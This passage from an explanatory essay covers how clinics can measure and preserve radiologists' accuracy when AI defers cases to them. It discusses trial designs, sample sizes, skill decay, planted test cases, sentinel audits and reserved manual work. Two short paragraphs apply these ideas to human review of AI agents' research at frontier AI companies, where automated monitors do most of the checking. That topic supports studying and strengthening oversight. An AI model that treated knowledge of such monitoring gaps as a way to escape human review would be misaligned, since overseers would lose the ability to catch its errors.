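| New regime until yesterday, old regime today | 79% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 3 points, perhaps because a shorter queue leaves people fresher, so radiologists would appear more accurate under the new regime in a one-day trial. Habituation then lowers accuracy by 9 points, making the global effect a loss of 6. The skilling effect, which compares people who have just gone back to the old regime with people who never left it, is a loss of 3.

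To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge". One group stays under the old regime throughout, and another works under the new one throughout. A third switches to the new regime at staggered times, and a fourth starts under it and switches back at staggered times. This design leaves fewer participants in each group, so a simple two-group comparison can estimate the global effect more precisely. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with adaptation.

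### Switching back and forth, or raising coverage in steps

A clinic with too few radiologists to split into groups could alternate all of them between the two regimes, which statisticians call a switchback design. Each radiologist then serves as their own comparison. However, people's behaviour in one period may still reflect the previous one, a problem known as carry-over.

Suppose accuracy is 82% under the old regime, settles at 76% under the new one, and moves by 1.5 points a week after each switch. If a clinic starts with the new regime and switches every two weeks, accuracy will repeatedly fall from 82% to 79% under the new regime and return to 82% under the old one. It averages 80.5% under both, so the trial shows no difference. If each period lasts eight weeks and the clinic discards the first four as a washout, it measures the full six-point difference but loses half its data. No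 washout is long enough for skills that people don't regain, so switchback trials are better suited to measuring the effects of workload, case mix and what the screen shows.

The clinic could instead raise coverage gradually, from 30% to 50% to 70%, and stop if human accuracy falls too far. This exposes fewer patients to a bad policy. It also shows how accuracy changes with coverage, whereas a regression discontinuity gives the effect only at the current threshold. The deferred scans get harder at each step, so the clinic should expect average accuracy to fall. It should compare accuracy across steps on the 300 highest-scoring scans in each 1,000, which go to radiologists at every step.

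Even on those scans, accuracy might change because of new equipment or a new intake of trainees. If several teams take part, the clinic can use a stepped-wedge design, randomising the order in which teams move to higher coverage and comparing teams at different levels in the same month. This design remains rare in cardiovascular medicine, where AI trials are fairly common. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* found two among 31 randomised trials. Of the 27 with two parallel groups, 22 randomised individuals and five randomised clusters such as clinics.

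### How many cases and how many readers

Suppose the clinic wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If every answer were independent, the number of deferred cases it would need in each arm of the trial is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

For a fall from 82% to 79%, $n$ is about 2,730. But answers from the same radiologist resemble each other, because some radiologists are better than others. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this resemblance. If each radiologist reads $m$ deferred cases, the trial needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many cases. With 100 cases per radiologist and $\rho = 0.02$, that is 2.98 times as many.

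| Fall to detect | Deferred cases per arm if answers were independent | Deferred cases per arm with 100 per reader | Readers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% to 79% | 2,730 | 8,140 | 82 |
| 82% to 76% | 720 | 2,140 | 22 |
| 82% to 70% | 195 | 580 | 6 |

If the policy defers a fifth of cases, each arm needs about 40,700 cases to yield 8,140 deferred ones. Giving each radiologist more deferred cases only slightly reduces the number of radiologists needed. With 400 each, the trial still needs 62 radiologists per arm, and it would need at least 55 however many cases each one read, because extra cases don't average out the differences between radiologists. If every radiologist worked under both regimes, those differences would cancel, and about 27 radiologists with 100 cases under each regime would be enough. This assumes no carry-over and that all radiologists respond to the change in the same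 way.

Few clinics can run the trial in the first row on their own. The trial in the last row is much more practical, and it tests for a fall in accuracy to the tipping point. The formula underestimates how many readers are needed when there are only six per arm, so a real trial should have more. A clinic could use the smaller trial to rule out a fall that large, then rely on monitoring to detect smaller changes.

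### Slow loss of skill

The median follow-up in the cardiovascular trials was six months. If human accuracy falls by one percentage point a quarter, it would be two points lower by then, and detecting that loss would take about 6,000 deferred cases per arm even if answers were independent.

An alternative is to repeat unaided tests, with radiologists from both groups reading under the old conditions every six months, each time using a new set of scans with known answers. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose combining such tests with a stepped-wedge rollout and recording how much practice and training people get between tests. This would help show whether lost practice explains a decline in accuracy. A second randomised comparison, in which some teams get extra training, could test whether training prevents the decline.

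The tests have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test using 100 scans with an error to find and 100 without would measure sensitivity, $d'$, with a standard error of about 0.25. In their illustration, the loss of sensitivity in one period is about half that size, which corresponds to a fall in detection from 50% to about 45%. Testing one radiologist once a year would therefore reveal little, so the clinic would have to pool results across people or wait longer between tests.

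A formal test measures what people can do when they try. If the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had lost motivation rather than ability, they might have passed a test while still missing adenomas in ordinary work.

### Planted cases

An organisation can measure accuracy in ordinary work by mixing cases with known answers into the normal queue. Airports have the most experience of this. Their threat image projection systems add a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted.

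In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, in which someone tried to smuggle a real prohibited item through. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. Planted images were therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

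About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough ranking, as long as average hit rates stayed below 90%. Above that, screeners' scores were too similar to distinguish well, and by the last six months a rough ranking took 189 images. Buser and colleagues recommend even more images if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. At a clinic where 3% of scans are planted cases, a radiologist would have to read about 3,300 scans to see 100 planted ones. Even then, a measured hit rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so detecting a three-point fall would require pooling results across staff.

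Planted images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to have a small effect on scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners and found that threats lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot. It estimates that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate at the airport from 11.7% to 12.8%.

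Planting cases changes the work as well as measuring it. Airports intend this effect, because more frequent targets and immediate feedback should counteract screeners' tendency to miss rare threats. If a clinic plants cancer cases during a trial and then stops, radiologists may become less accurate than the trial indicated. Planting also creates a risk that a screener who reports a threat and learns that nothing was planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

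A clinic that plants only scans showing cancer can measure how often clinicians miss cancers but not how often they raise false alarms, so it should also plant some healthy scans with confirmed results. It must remove planted cases before anyone acts on them. As Gan and Gan point out, planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

AI companies could test their own staff this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors now do most of the checking of AI agents' research work, and less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper proposes measuring how reliably those human reviewers catch problems that the monitors miss or pass on. No company has published such a test.

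### Sentinel audits

Planted cases can also give people a reason to check the machine. Suppose a company pays workers a reward $R$ for each correct answer, and the machine's visible answer is wrong with probability $p$. A worker who makes effort $e$ catches a share $e$ of the machine's errors, at a personal cost of $e^2/2$. The worker does best by choosing $e = Rp$. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the company has to pay 80 units per correct answer to get workers to catch 80% of the machine's errors, although the effort costs each worker only 0.32.

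Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if payment depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain workers' effort grows without limit as the machine improves. They propose showing workers a deliberately wrong machine answer on a random share $s$ of tasks and paying a bonus $b$ for each one they correct. A worker's optimal effort is then $e = sb$, which doesn't depend on how good the machine is. With wrong answers planted on 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, workers again catch 80% of errors, but the expected bonus is only 0.64 per task.

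The company also has to pay for sentinels, which are planted cases with known answers. If workers can recognise them, they will check only those. One solution is to reuse the machine's past mistakes, which are hard to spot without checking the answer. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated workers who all respond to payment in the same known way. Real radiologists have other motives, and some might trust the machine less after seeing a run of planted errors.

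The scheme suits people who review a machine that is nearly always right, such as developers approving an agent's commands. On the deferred scans in the 1,000-case example, the machine is wrong 30% of the time, so ordinary payment for accuracy would need a reward of only about 2.7 units. If the clinic hides the machine's answer, radiologists can't copy it.

### Random double review

A simpler check is to have a second reader review a random sample of real, completed cases. The first reader doesn't know which cases will be reviewed. Each sampled case needs a second reading, and a third if the two readers disagree. The check misses mistakes that both readers make, and a second reader who can see the first answer may simply agree with it.

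Tracking accuracy over time requires a random sample of cases. A clinic that reviews only suspicious cases will find more errors per review, but it can't tell whether errors are becoming more common or it is getting better at choosing cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff at AI companies still understand the research their systems produce, and it recommends selecting at least some audits at random for this reason.

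If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Measuring the failure rate takes far more audits. To estimate accuracy of around 82% to within three percentage points, a clinic would need to review about 630 deferred cases.

### Reserved manual work

An organisation can also have people keep doing some work that the machine could do, and there is experimental evidence that this helps with monitoring. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants watch an automated engine display while doing two other flight tasks. Some did the engine task by hand for ten minutes midway through. Once the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. The experiment lasted only about an hour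 and a half, so it shows an effect on attention but isn't evidence about skill over several years.

Regulators in other industries already require practice. Gan and Gan describe American rules that require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and all operators take an annual operating test. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 pilots, recent flying practice predicted manual skill better than total experience did. This supports requiring regular practice, although the study was observational.

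Without such a rule, an organisation may have good financial reasons to let skill decline. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a strong automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked. The organisation therefore kept no routine practice, and it caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. An organisation with a weaker checker caught 86.8% while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. Both were minimising their total expected costs, including all the harm from missed errors. Retraining after a failure can come too late. If people lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with about 37% more ability than the minimum required.

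In the 1,000-case example, the clinic could send radiologists a random tenth of the 800 scans that the machine would normally keep, so they would read 280 scans instead of 200. If their answers were final on the extra 80, the team would get about four more wrong, because people are right on 89.5% of such scans and the machine on 95%. The clinic could avoid most of these extra errors by letting the machine's answer stand unless a third reader overrules it, but radiologists who know that an answer won't count may take less care.

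The extra scans also give the clinic human answers on cases that people would otherwise never see, which it needs to reconsider its threshold. But they also make the queue longer and reduce the share of hard cases in it. Human accuracy in a clinic that reserves extra scans for people is therefore a poor guide to human accuracy in one that doesn't.

### Guidance for trials and monitoring

Current reporting guidelines cover human factors in general terms. DECIDE-AI applies to early clinical studies, SPIRIT-AI to trial protocols and CONSORT-AI to trial reports. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a silent trial, then a study of usability, automation bias and how often clinicians override the system, in line with DECIDE-AI, and then a randomised trial. It cites SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI for describing the workflow, human-AI interaction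 and error handling. A trial could report all of this and still randomise individual cases.

Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet, though an international project called CANAIRI is developing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found many proposals for overseeing clinical AI but little direct evidence of how organisations actually monitor, adapt and retire it after deployment.

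Most medical AI reaches the market without a trial that could measure $\delta$. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration to registered prospective trials, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three devices.

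The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they have.
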